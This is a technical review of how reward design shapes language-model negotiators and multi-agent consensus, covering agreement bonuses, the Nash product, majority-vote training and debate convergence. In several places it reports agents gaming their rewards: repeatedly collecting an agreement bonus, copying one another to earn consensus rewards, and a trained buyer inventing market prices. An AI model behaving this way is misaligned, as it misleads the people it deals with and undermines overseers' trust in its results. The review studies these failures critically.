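Suppose an agent can walk away with 5 and its partner offers a deal worth 3. If the designer adds a bonus A for reaching agreement, accepting earns 3 + A. The agent then accepts when A is above 2, although the deal itself is worth 2 less than walking away. In every negotiation, the bonus lowers the minimum offer the agent will accept by A.

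A partner that learns this can offer less. A bonus of 2.5 lowers the minimum acceptable offer from slightly more than 5 to slightly more than 2.5, and the partner can keep the difference.

If both agents receive a bonus for agreeing, they may accept a deal that leaves both worse off before the bonus is counted. Suppose each can walk away with 5, but a deal would give them only 8 to divide. An equal split gives each agent 4, yet both accept it if the bonus is above 1. The agreement rate is then 100%, but their total payoff, excluding the bonus, falls from 10 to 8.

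A penalty for failing to agree affects the agent's choice in the same way as a bonus for agreeing. Leaving the walk-away value out of the reward also has this effect. If the agent could walk away with 5 but the program gives it 0 when talks fail, the agent chooses as if it had an agreement bonus of 5. This is easy to overlook because, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes, designers usually leave the walk-away value implicit.

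The program should also give any bonus only once, when the talks end. Otherwise agents can collect it repeatedly, as the negotiators did when they kept moving apart and approaching again.

### When bad deals and failed talks earn the same

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to haggle over the price of an item. Each side has a private reservation price, the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. The gap between the two prices is the surplus a deal can divide. In some negotiations the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would harm at least one side.

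The models first learned by imitating recorded negotiations, then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The reward included up to 1.5 points for well-formed actions and consistent offers, plus the agent's share of the surplus. That share counted as zero if talks failed or the agent made a harmful deal. A seller that lost $20 on a sale therefore scored no worse than one that walked away, as if it had received an agreement bonus equal to its loss.

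| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller: agreement rate when a good deal was possible | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B buyer: share of the surplus | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B seller: harmful deals when no good deal was possible | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| The same, against a partner not used in training | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

The first three rows show results against GPT-4.1. After imitation taught the models to hold out for good terms, reinforcement learning taught them to close deals. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this reversal to the reward and suggest explicitly penalizing harmful deals. But the larger model's rate of harmful deals as a seller never exceeded 0.25%, so this flaw in the reward doesn't affect every model equally.

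Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a reward that makes refusing a bad deal the better choice. A buyer's reward for a deal is

(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

with a lower limit of −1. With a budget of $50 and a seller's cost of $30, a price of $35 earns 0.75. If the seller's cost is $60, a deal at that price earns −1, while walking away earns 0. The program also ends the episode with a reward of −1 if the buyer offers more than its budget.

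This buyer received no agreement bonus. Early in training, it learned to open with offers so low that talks often deadlocked. It later learned to persuade the seller and close deals. A bonus might have shortened this early phase, but the buyer learned to agree without one. It trained against a single seller model, which the program prevented from selling below cost.

A threshold that separates good deals from bad ones can still make an agent too cautious. In one of the negotiations in *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), the reward is the deal's value divided by 50 if that value is at least the agent's walk-away value, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the walk-away value is 40, and the agent can either accept a deal worth 41 or hold out for one worth 65 with an even chance of failure. Accepting earns 0.82 and holding out earns 0.65 on average, so the agent accepts. But failure would leave it with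 40, so holding out is worth 52.5 on average, compared with 41 for accepting. If the reward were the gain over the walk-away value, accepting would earn 1 and holding out would earn 12.5 on average, so the agent would hold out.

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, deliberately gave their seller no alternative to a deal. The seller earns between 0 and 1 for a contract, depending on the terms, and −0.3 if talks fail, so even the worst contract is better than none. This reward is consistent with their simulation, but if a company using the seller had another offer worth 0.4 on this scale, the training would still favour accepting a contract worth 0.1.

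### Dialogue Diplomats

Bolleddu presents "context-aware reward shaping" as one of three main parts of Dialogue Diplomats. The other two are a neural network with three levels, for individual moves, coalitions and the course of the talks, and a protocol that leads agents from opening positions through proposals and arguments to a final deal. The system's objective is

J = a × (sum of all agents' utilities) + b × consensus − c × time

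Time means the number of rounds or the time elapsed. Each agent trains on a reward with four parts:

r_i = λ₁ × outcome + λ₂ × process + λ₃ × social + λ₄ × intrinsic

The outcome term depends on the result of the negotiation, and the process term gives feedback during it. The social term rewards constructive contributions to the dialogue. The intrinsic term rewards exploration, such as learning the other agents' preferences.

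Bolleddu gives no values for the seven weights in these two formulas and no equations for the four reward terms, so a reader can't calculate when agreement would outweigh an agent's own interests. The objective includes the agents' utilities only as a sum, which doesn't reflect how a deal divides the value. Neither formula includes what an agent would get by walking away.

The reward formula accounts for context only through the λ weights, which Bolleddu tuned to each domain and which stay fixed within a negotiation. Bolleddu also mentions discounting that changes with the phase of the talks, but doesn't specify how it changes.

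The table compares the system with three of its five baselines. Bolleddu doesn't define the consensus rate, which is presumably the share of negotiations that end in agreement.

| Method | Consensus rate | Time | Social welfare score | Inequality (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 67.3% | 142.5 s | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Alternating offers | 71.5% | 135.8 s | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| QMIX | 78.2% | 115.3 s | 0.76 | 0.39 |
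| Dialogue Diplomats | 94.2% | 88.6 s | 0.89 | 0.23 |

The 16-point lead over QMIX is large, but Bolleddu reports no measure of spread between runs and doesn't state whether the baselines trained on the same reward. If only Dialogue Diplomats earned a reward for consensus, its consensus rate would likely be higher whatever the quality of the deals. The headline rates of 94.2% and 78.2% also appear in a separate test as the results for groups of five agents, so they may not be averages over groups of different sizes. With 50 agents, the rates were 82.6% for Dialogue Diplomats and 47.8% for QMIX.

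Bolleddu's text and tables are inconsistent about how much the reward shaping contributes. In the table, the consensus rate without it is 76.3%, 17.9 points below the full system. The text gives the contribution as 3.5 points, which is the difference between this row and the one above it, for a system without the attention mechanism. That would be correct if each row removed one more component than the last, but the row labels suggest that each removes only one. The shaping could therefore be among the most important parts of the system or a minor one.

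The claimed time saving of 37.8% has a similar problem. Bolleddu describes it as a comparison with the baseline average, but it is calculated from 142.5 seconds, the time for independent learners, which are the slowest baseline. The average of all five baselines is 132.1 seconds, which makes the saving 33%. The saving compared with QMIX is 23%.

A high agreement rate can include deals that are bad for one or both sides. The welfare and inequality scores suggest that agents did better on average and shared the value more equally, but some may still have signed deals worth less than walking away. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting a separate agreement rate for negotiations where no good deal is possible, since a high rate there is a failure. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating language models, also measures more than the agreement rate, because measuring outcomes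 alone hides systematic failures.

Rewarding agreeable behavior may not raise the agreement rate. When Bergemann and colleagues compared five models released in 2025, the buyer that conceded fastest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the lowest agreement rate when a good deal was possible (86.4%) and kept the smallest share of the surplus (24.3%). The buyer that conceded most slowly, o3, reached agreement in 98.0% of such cases and kept 47.2% of the surplus. A comparison of five models can't establish that conceding quickly caused the difference, but it is a reason to test a reward for concessions before relying on it.

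### Selfish and prosocial negotiators

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) is an early comparison of individual and joint rewards. Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and neither knows how much the other values each item. They take turns proposing a split until one accepts, and both earn nothing if time runs out. Selfish agents earn the value of their own items, while prosocial agents earn the combined value of both agents' items.

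The table shows the joint value as a percentage of the maximum. In some versions, agents could see each other's proposals or send strings of symbols that had no meaning at first.

| What agents could exchange | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 95% |
| Symbols | 75% | 99% |
| Symbols and proposals | 87% | 92% |

Selfish agents never learned to use the symbols, but they learned to compromise when proposals were visible. Prosocial agents used the symbols to share what they valued. The prosocial reward mattered more than communication, since these agents reached 95% even without exchanging anything. They were also easy to exploit. In mixed groups, a selfish agent facing prosocial partners got between 76% and 100% of the value available to it.

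With a known limit of ten turns, an agent could wait until its last chance and then make a very unequal offer, which its partner had to accept or get nothing. Cao and colleagues removed this advantage by varying the turn limit at random.

In more recent experiments, selfish agents also took value from their partners. When Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers with 12 and 31 billion parameters at their standard learning rate, the buyers' losses equalled 88% and 93% of the sellers' gains, and the joint value did not measurably change. At three times that rate, about half of the gain came from the buyers and the joint value rose slightly. The same selfish reward can therefore lead agents to create and take value in different proportions.

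Selfish negotiators can also reach reasonable divisions when they have alternatives. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained agents to form teams and divide a reward of 1. Each agent earned only its own share, with no bonus for agreeing. The divisions were close to the Shapley value, a standard measure of fair shares. In this game, an agent's Shapley value is the proportion of all possible joining orders in which its arrival makes the team large enough to succeed.

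Suppose three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats in a parliament, and a government needs 50. Any two parties can form one, so each has a Shapley value of one third. The smallest party can demand as much as the others because they also need a partner. An agreement bonus would weaken this bargaining power by making agents more willing to accept the first offer.

### Rewards scaled to what was attainable

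A good result in one negotiation may be a poor one in another, because the parties' interests conflict more in some than in others. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes SocialRL, which corrects for this when training a 4-billion-parameter language model on six kinds of negotiation. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 only at the end, based on how much the outcome is worth to its own side. It earns 0 if talks run out of time, but if a game has an explicit walk-away action, the agent keeps the payoff for using it.

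In price negotiations, the reward is the agent's share of the bargaining range. In games with several issues, the program first calculates a reference value m. When agents divide items, m is the most that an agent could get from an efficient split in which neither prefers the other's share. In job negotiations, it comes from the contract that gives the worse-off side as much as possible. If z is the agent's result as a fraction of the maximum, the reward is

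r = [σ((z − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)] / [σ((1 − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)]

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve. A result of 0.6 earns 0.64 when the reference is 0.5, but only 0.35 when it is 0.8. The fair split only calibrates the scale, and an agent still earns more by taking more than its fair share.

The curve also affects how much risk an agent will take. With a reference of 0.5, a certain result of 0.25 earns a reward of 0.17. An even chance of 0.5 or nothing has the same average result but earns an average reward of 0.25. An agent with a poor offer therefore has a reason to hold out for a better one, even at the risk of failure.

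The table gives average scores before and after training on each task, with GPT-5.5 for comparison.

| Task | Before training | After training | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.665 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.559 |
| Prices of second-hand goods | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.746 |
| Job contracts | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
| Meeting times | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.702 |
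| Purchases in an online marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.985 |

For the two price tasks, the model imitated demonstrations before reinforcement learning, so the reward doesn't account for the whole gain. In the marketplace, the untrained buyer revealed its budget in 62% of its opening messages, and the trained buyer almost never did.

Without an agreement bonus, reinforcement learning raised the agreement rate in one task and lowered it in another. When agents divided books, hats and balls, 0.5% of talks failed after reinforcement learning, compared with 4.5% for a model that had only imitated demonstrations. When agents negotiated meeting times, the share of talks that led to a meeting fell from 92% to 74%. But the agent got its side's best available time in 38% of cases, up from 16%, and outcomes worth nothing fell from 63% to 35%. If those outcomes include failed talks, as the reward rule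 implies, meetings at the worst possible time fell from 55% of all cases to 9%. The starting figures for the meeting task come from a model trained on the marketplace task, which Hua and colleagues used as a stand-in for the untrained model.

Whether fewer meetings are an improvement depends on the value assigned to walking away without one. The worst available time and no meeting both earn a reward of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer a meeting at that time to none. This is reasonable for an optional chat but not for a medical appointment. A suitable time existed in every case, so the other party also lost a meeting with each additional failure.

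Rewarding only outcomes leaves the agent's conduct unconstrained. The trained buyer of second-hand goods sometimes supported its offers with invented market prices, which Hua and colleagues regard as a limitation. To discourage this, a designer would need a penalty for false statements, which is a different kind of conduct term from a reward for being agreeable.

### Zero for failed negotiations

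*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina et al., 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model with 14 billion parameters to negotiate with a frozen copy of itself. The two agents negotiate over moral and practical dilemmas, such as how a therapist should respond when a client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. They have opposing priorities, such as protecting confidentiality and securing justice. A second language model judges whether they have agreed on a concrete plan. If they agree within seven turns, the judge scores a final summary from 0 to 5 for how well the solution expands people's knowledge, power, vitality and concern for others. Negotiations that don't reach agreement in that time score 0.

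This reward includes no separate value for either side. The agents have instructions to respect their own priorities, but the score doesn't measure whether they did. A typical agreement might score 4, so reaching one is worth 4 more than holding out, even if one agent gives up its priority completely.

The training method increases the pressure to agree. It scores eight negotiations over the same dilemma, subtracts the average from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose seven score 4 and one fails and scores 0. The average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.32, so each success gets a learning signal of +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. Here the model learns mainly to avoid failing. Differences in the quality of agreements dominate the signal only when all eight succeed.

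During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The average lowest score in each group rose from about 1.6 to 3.9. A different model, GPT-5.2, rated the trained model better than the original at resolving conflicts in 57% of comparisons when both models always generated their most likely words, and in 63% when they generated words with some randomness.

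Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise, and their own comparison shows that it need not mean better solutions. A model they trained on the same values without negotiation also agreed faster than the original, in 1.7 rounds instead of 2.1, but GPT-5.2 preferred its solutions in only 40% of comparisons. The negotiating model beat this model in 68% of comparisons, so negotiation training improved the solutions as well as the speed. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of giving failed talks a score of zero from the effects of the dilemmas and the opposing priorities.

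### The Nash product

John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems in 1950 that can serve as a reward without a separate agreement bonus. It multiplies the agents' gains over their walk-away values:

Nash product = (U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂)

U is the value of the deal to an agent, and d is the value the agent gets by walking away. Suppose d is 5 for Agent 1 and 2 for Agent 2.

| Outcome | Value to Agent 1 | Value to Agent 2 | Total | Gains | Nash product |
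|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal A | 3 | 13 | 16 | −2 and 11 | −22 |
| Deal B | 6 | 9 | 15 | 1 and 7 | 7 |
| Deal C | 8 | 6 | 14 | 3 and 4 | 12 |
| Deal D | 10 | 3 | 13 | 5 and 1 | 5 |
| No deal | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Deal A has the highest total even though it harms Agent 1, and an agreement bonus wouldn't change this because every deal would receive it. The Nash product is highest for Deal C. It is above zero for any deal that benefits both agents, so it already rewards worthwhile agreements. Changing the units of one agent's values can change the ranking under a plain sum, but not under the Nash product.

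Multiplying the agents' gains can reward a deal that harms both sides, because the product of two losses is positive. A deal worth 3 to Agent 1 and 0 to Agent 2 leaves each of them 2 worse off, but the product is (−2) × (−2) = 4. The program should therefore check each gain separately. If it gives harmful deals a reward of 0, as in Bergemann and colleagues' training, they earn as much as walking away. Using the lowest gain as the reward for these deals, here −2, makes refusing the better choice.

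The product of the agents' gains can also be hard to learn from. If ten agents each gain 0.5, the product is only about 0.001, barely more than the reward for failed talks. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, but a gain of 0.5 then contributes −0.69 and a gain of zero gives minus infinity, so the designer has to choose a separate reward for failure. If that reward is 0, failed talks earn more than a deal that gives everyone 0.5, which brings back the problem of setting an agreement bonus.

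Choosing to maximise the product of the agents' gains is also a choice about fairness. Suppose two agents divide a pie. Agent 1's value is its share x, while Agent 2's is the square root of its share, so Agent 2 values a small slice more than Agent 1 does. The Nash product x√(1 − x) is highest when Agent 1 gets two thirds. Maximising the smaller gain instead gives Agent 1 about 62%, as does the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives both agents the same fraction of the most they could get.

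The Nash product is a group reward, so it suits a designer who is responsible for both sides. An agent that represents one person would give up value under it, as Agent 1 would by choosing Deal C over Deal D. Imitating people isn't an easy alternative for a designer who wants high joint gains. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) reports that common models trained on human negotiations over camping supplies captured almost none of the possible joint gain.

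In a simulation, the trainer sets every agent's values and can calculate the product exactly. Real parties keep their walk-away values private and can gain by exaggerating them. If Agent 1 claims it can walk away with 7.5 instead of 5, the product falls to 2 for Deal C and 2.5 for Deal D. Deal D then earns the higher reward, and Agent 1 gets 10 instead of 8.

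## Consensus rewards for teams of language models

A factual question has a right answer whatever the agents decide, unlike a negotiation, where they can settle on any terms that suit them. Agreement on a factual question is therefore useful mainly as evidence that the answer is right. Rewarding agreement for its own sake weakens that evidence, because agents can then earn more reward by copying one another than by working out the answer.

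### Individual correctness, agreement and correct consensus

Deshmukh and colleagues, who developed the COSAC credit method, tested two rewards on a team of four agents that answer a multiple-choice question in turn. The first is

individual correctness = share of agents that give the correct answer

Despite its name, this is a group reward, because all four agents learn from the same average. The second is

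correct consensus = share of agents that give the most common answer if that answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

A weight α between 0 and 1 blends them:

team reward = α × individual correctness + (1 − α) × correct consensus

A bare agreement bonus would instead equal the share of agents that give the most common answer, right or wrong.

| Answers from four agents | Individual correctness | Correct consensus | Even blend (α = 0.5) | Bare agreement bonus |
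|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three right, one wrong | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Two right, two with different wrong answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One right, three with the same wrong answer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| All with the same wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Deshmukh and colleagues' two rewards are equal whenever the most common answer is correct, because the agents that gave it are then the only correct ones. The rewards differ only when the correct agents are outvoted or lose a tie. The blend therefore affects only the team's reward in those cases, which is 0.25α when one agent out of four is correct. The bare bonus is 0.75 when three of the four agents agree on a wrong answer, the same as when three are right.

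Rewarding a correct minority helps agents escape a shared mistake. If three agents have settled on the same wrong answer, a correct answer from the fourth doesn't raise the correct-consensus reward unless it changes the answers of agents that answer after it. Unanimous error can therefore be an equilibrium, as it was for the drivers who all took detours. With any α above zero, a single agent raises the reward by switching to the correct answer. Under the bare bonus, the same switch lowers the team's reward by 0.25.

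The correct-consensus reward also favours copying, even though it gives nothing for a wrong majority. Suppose four agents answer a question with two options, each is right 60% of the time on its own, and a coin toss breaks ties. If the agents answer independently, their most common answer is right 65% of the time, and the correct-consensus reward averages 0.48. If three agents copy the first, the team is right only 60% of the time, but the reward averages 0.60 because the correct answers are always unanimous. A reward for individual correctness averages 0.60 in both cases, so it gives no reason to copy. Deshmukh and colleagues told the agents to think independently, but the correct-consensus reward can encourage them to copy.

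### COSAC's ARC test

Deshmukh and colleagues ran the test on ten school science questions from the ARC benchmark, choosing ones on which the agents disagreed at first and had room to improve. Each agent used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and saw the earlier agents' reasoning and answers. Each training run used one question, with eight attempts in each of 25 rounds.

The table compares COSAC with shared credit, which gives all agents the same learning signal. The learning-curve score is the average team reward over all of training, so teams that learn quickly score higher.

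| Reward | Learning curve: shared credit | Learning curve: COSAC | Final: shared credit | Final: COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus (α = 0) | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| Even blend (α = 0.5) | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Individual correctness (α = 1) | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that individual credit is most valuable when success depends on agreement. COSAC's lead on the learning curve was 0.058 under both correct consensus and the even blend, but only 0.019 under individual correctness. But with only ten questions, the evidence is weak. If the two methods' results are independent, only the lead under the even blend is more than twice its standard error.

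The test doesn't show which blend gives better answers, because each row of the table reports a different reward. The same answers can never score higher on correct consensus than on individual correctness. For example, a team with three correct agents in half its attempts and one in the other half scores 0.5 on individual correctness and 0.375 on correct consensus. COSAC's score could therefore rise from 0.721 to 0.757 down the table even if the agents' answers stayed the same.

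A fair comparison would test all the trained teams on new questions and score them on the same measure, such as how often each team's most common answer is right. The ARC scores come from the training questions, so a high final score means that a team learned the answer to one question.

The rewards also check only the chosen option, not the reasoning behind it. In one recorded attempt at a question about which material would spread out to fill a larger container, two agents chose air, which is correct, and two chose water. One of the agents that chose air had written that "only a solid expands to fill space". The program broke the tie in favour of air, so the team earned 0.5 under both rewards. If it had broken the tie in favour of water, the same answers would have earned a correct-consensus reward of 0.

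### Paying the team for its best answer

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, reward a team if any of its members succeeds. They trained teams of four copies of a small language model, which work at the same time and send one another messages when they choose. Every agent in a team gets the same reward:

team reward = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's text allowance used)

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds with half its allowance earns 0.875.

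Jha and colleagues rejected a sum over agents because a larger team would earn more just for being larger. They rejected an average because it encourages agents to solve the problem separately and then argue towards a consensus. If one of four agents is correct, the average is 0.25, and it reaches 1 only when the other three adopt that agent's answer. Under the best-answer reward, S is already 1, so persuading the others adds text without raising the reward. Agents can also try unlikely approaches without lowering the reward if a teammate succeeds.

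The researchers tested the method on two tasks. In number sorting, each of four agents starts with one private number, and at least one has to submit all four numbers in order. In the maze task, each agent explores its own copy of the same maze, and the team succeeds as soon as one agent finds the exit. The table gives success rates for teams of four on new problems.

| Training | Number sorting | Maze |
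|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.6% | 84.9% |
| Team reward with messages | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| Own reward with messages | 12.5% | 90.6% |
| Imitating successful teams | 34.9% | – |
| Team reward without messages | – | 70.3% |
| Agents trained alone, best of four | – | 80.2% |

Number sorting is a public goods problem when each agent earns a reward only for its own list. Sending a number helps only the sender's teammates, so agents learned to wait for others to share first, and many never sent anything. Under the team reward, about 80% of teams learned to have each agent broadcast once.

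In the maze, individual rewards worked as well as the team reward, because reports of dead ends help any agent that reads them. The maze agents had also learned from demonstrations how to divide the search before reinforcement learning began. By then, teams with messages already succeeded 15 percentage points more often than teams without them, so most of the final 19-point gap did not come from the reward.

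These comparisons support using a team reward when agents hold information that others need, although Jha and colleagues trained each version only once. They did not train a team on an average or a consensus reward, so the comparisons don't test the argument against average rewards.

The best-answer reward assumes that something outside the team can recognise the best answer. This is easy in a maze, but a team that has to give a user one answer must still choose among its members' answers, and this reward doesn't teach it to choose. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), ten copies of Ministral-3-8B, with no further training, debated hard exam questions. At least one copy had the correct answer on 81% of the questions, but the team's vote was correct on only 62%.

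### Majority vote as a training reward

Designers can reward agreement without an answer key, which they would need to reward correctness. *Test-time reinforcement learning*, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses agreement to train a model on unlabelled questions. As *TTVS* (2026) describes it, the model writes several solutions to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Each solution earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise.

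The solutions come from one model rather than a team, but the incentive is the same as with a bare agreement bonus. If three of four solutions share a wrong answer and the fourth is correct, each of the three gets a reward of 1 and the fourth gets 0. The average reward is 0.75, the same as under the bare bonus.

A label chosen by majority vote is right more often than a typical attempt when the correct answer is the model's most common one. If a wrong answer is more common, extra attempts make the label more likely to be wrong. The table shows how often the label is wrong for a question with two possible answers.

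| Chance that one attempt is right | Label wrong with 3 attempts | Label wrong with 101 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 43% | 16% |
| 45% | 57% | 84% |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error in majority voting. In a small sample, the vote can differ by chance from the model's usual answer. That usual answer can also be wrong, which the trainer generally can't detect without outside information. To reduce the harm from chance, they update the model more cautiously on questions where the vote is unreliable. Their method matched or beat the strongest earlier majority-vote method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, covering mathematics and knowledge questions. This supports cautious updates, but they don't solve the problem of a model that is consistently wrong.

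*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how training can then collapse. If a wrong answer wins the vote, the solutions that reach it earn a reward and the correct ones earn nothing. The update makes the wrong answer more likely, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Eventually almost every attempt gives the same wrong answer. Once all attempts earn the same reward, a training method that learns from differences in reward cannot correct the mistake.

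Wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, so the reward is least reliable where the model has most to learn. To correct this, the paper gives tool-verified answers more weight in the vote. This breaks the cycle because the reward no longer depends only on the model's agreement with itself.

### Wrong consensus without training

Language models also converge on wrong answers when they get no reward for agreeing. In a typical debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and then revise their own. The debate studies below prompt models without training them, so they can show how often models agree on a wrong answer before training, and therefore how often a bonus for agreement alone would reward errors at the start. Finding out what agents would learn from that bonus, or whether a reward for correct consensus would reduce the errors,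 would require training them.

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate 4,158 exam questions with up to ten options each. Each debate had four rounds, including the initial answers. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (23.9%) all three ended up giving the same wrong answer. This rate ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law.

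Of the 4,020 debates that ended unanimously, including those where the models agreed from the start, 586 (15%) ended on a wrong answer. A bonus for agreement alone would have been at its maximum in all 586, while a correct-consensus reward would have been zero.

Disputed questions tend to be hard, and the models might have got many of them wrong without talking, so the figure of 23.9% doesn't measure how much harm the debate did. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) makes a better comparison, in which three copies of a model either debate or revise their answers alone for the same number of rounds. It repeats this with three different small models.

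Debate raised the share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer by 3.1, 3.6 and 7.4 percentage points for the three models, compared with revising alone. For two of the models, the majority answer after debate was about one percentage point more accurate than the initial vote, and the third model's gain could be due to chance. Debate can therefore make a team slightly more accurate while also making it unanimously wrong more often.

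Batra and colleagues also estimated how many independent opinions the three agents were worth:

effective number of voters = 3/(1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. The result is 3 if their errors are independent (ρ = 0) and 1 if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions the agents initially disagreed on, there were 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when the agents revised alone. So after a long debate, agreement from the second and third agents adds almost no evidence that the answer is right.

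### Following the majority

Much of this convergence comes from agents adopting the answer that is already most common. When Batra and colleagues' agents started with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, they agreed on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams of ten, agents adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time.

Agents may decide on an answer before they write their reasons for it. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had just read the others' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Depending on the model, 49% to 65% of the agents that went on to change their answer in the debate already gave the new answer when interrupted, compared with 13% to 35% of agents that changed their answer while revising alone. A process reward for well-argued changes of mind could therefore reinforce explanations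 that had little to do with the change.

Agents can also lose a correct answer without following the majority. The table gives the accuracy of Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams after three rounds, where the first round is the initial answers.

| Model | Hard arithmetic: debate | Hard arithmetic: revising alone | Hard exam questions: debate | Hard exam questions: revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
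| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Agents were more accurate when they revised alone than when they read the others' work first in all six comparisons, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. The gap was largest for Ministral in arithmetic, where agents abandoned a correct answer 70% of the time after reading the others' work. They adopted the most common answer only 26.5% of the time, and agreed with one another less than when they revised alone. The extra text seems to have disrupted their reasoning rather than persuaded them.

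The wording of the instructions can also change how readily agents converge. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents how they related to one another. One version told them how to respond to one another's opinions and proposals. The researchers compared fully negative with fully positive relations in a team of three open-weight models that debated 1,000 exam questions.

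| Outcome on questions with initial disagreement | Negative relations | Positive relations |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous wrong answer | 11.2% | 32.0% |
| Unanimous correct answer | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| No unanimous answer | 66.2% | 23.1% |

Friendlier relations raised unanimity from 33.8% to 76.9%. Correct consensus doubled and wrong consensus nearly tripled, so the correct share of unanimous answers fell from 66.9% to 58.4%. An agreement bonus would depend only on unanimity, so it would favour the friendlier prompt.

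The increase from 11.2% to 32.0% is relative to negative relations, which are an artificial baseline, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding friendliness to an ordinary debate. Fully positive relations gave lower accuracy than no relational instructions in 10 of 12 comparisons across two teams, two sets of questions and three kinds of relation. The effect on agreement also depends on the models. In a team of GPT models, positive relations produced more agreement than negative ones in only one of six comparisons on factual questions.

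The same kind of instruction was more useful when agents had to coordinate. In a simulated fishery, where agents must jointly limit their catch, those with positive relations usually preserved the fish better than those with negative ones. Shared restraint is valuable in itself there, as in Commons Harvest, whereas agreeing on an exam answer helps only if the answer is right.

### Remedies for wrong consensus

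One way to reduce convergence is to make the agents more varied. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, models a group choosing between two options with an equation from physics:

next lean = tanh[(J × current lean + h)/T]

The lean runs from −1, when every agent chooses one option, to 1, when every agent chooses the other. J is the strength of conformity, h is the agents' initial bias, and T is the sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's output is. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. If J is 1 and h is only 0.01, the group settles with 50.5% of agents choosing the favoured option at T = 2, and about 98% at T = 0.5. In a large group, the shift towards consensus begins when J/T exceeds 1, because conformity then amplifies a small lean faster than randomness removes it.

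Okawa's experiments followed this pattern. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano recommended investments and discussed them over seven rounds. At temperatures below 0.5, they quickly converged on portfolios biased towards US shares. Higher temperatures made the group more resistant to its initial bias, and mixing different kinds of agents also weakened the effect.

Variety does not fully solve the problem. The team in *From Debate to Decision* combined models from three developers, yet it still agreed unanimously on a wrong answer in nearly a quarter of its disputes. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised Qwen's temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, the rate at which it followed the majority rose by 3.4 percentage points in arithmetic but fell from 85.5% to 80.9% on exam questions.

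Showing each agent fewer answers also helped little. In arithmetic, Qwen agents followed the majority 69.4% of the time when they saw two other agents' answers, compared with 73.4% when they saw nine. Debate was never more accurate than revising alone, which needed less than half as much text. For copies of the same small model, the simplest remedy may be to let them revise separately and then vote.

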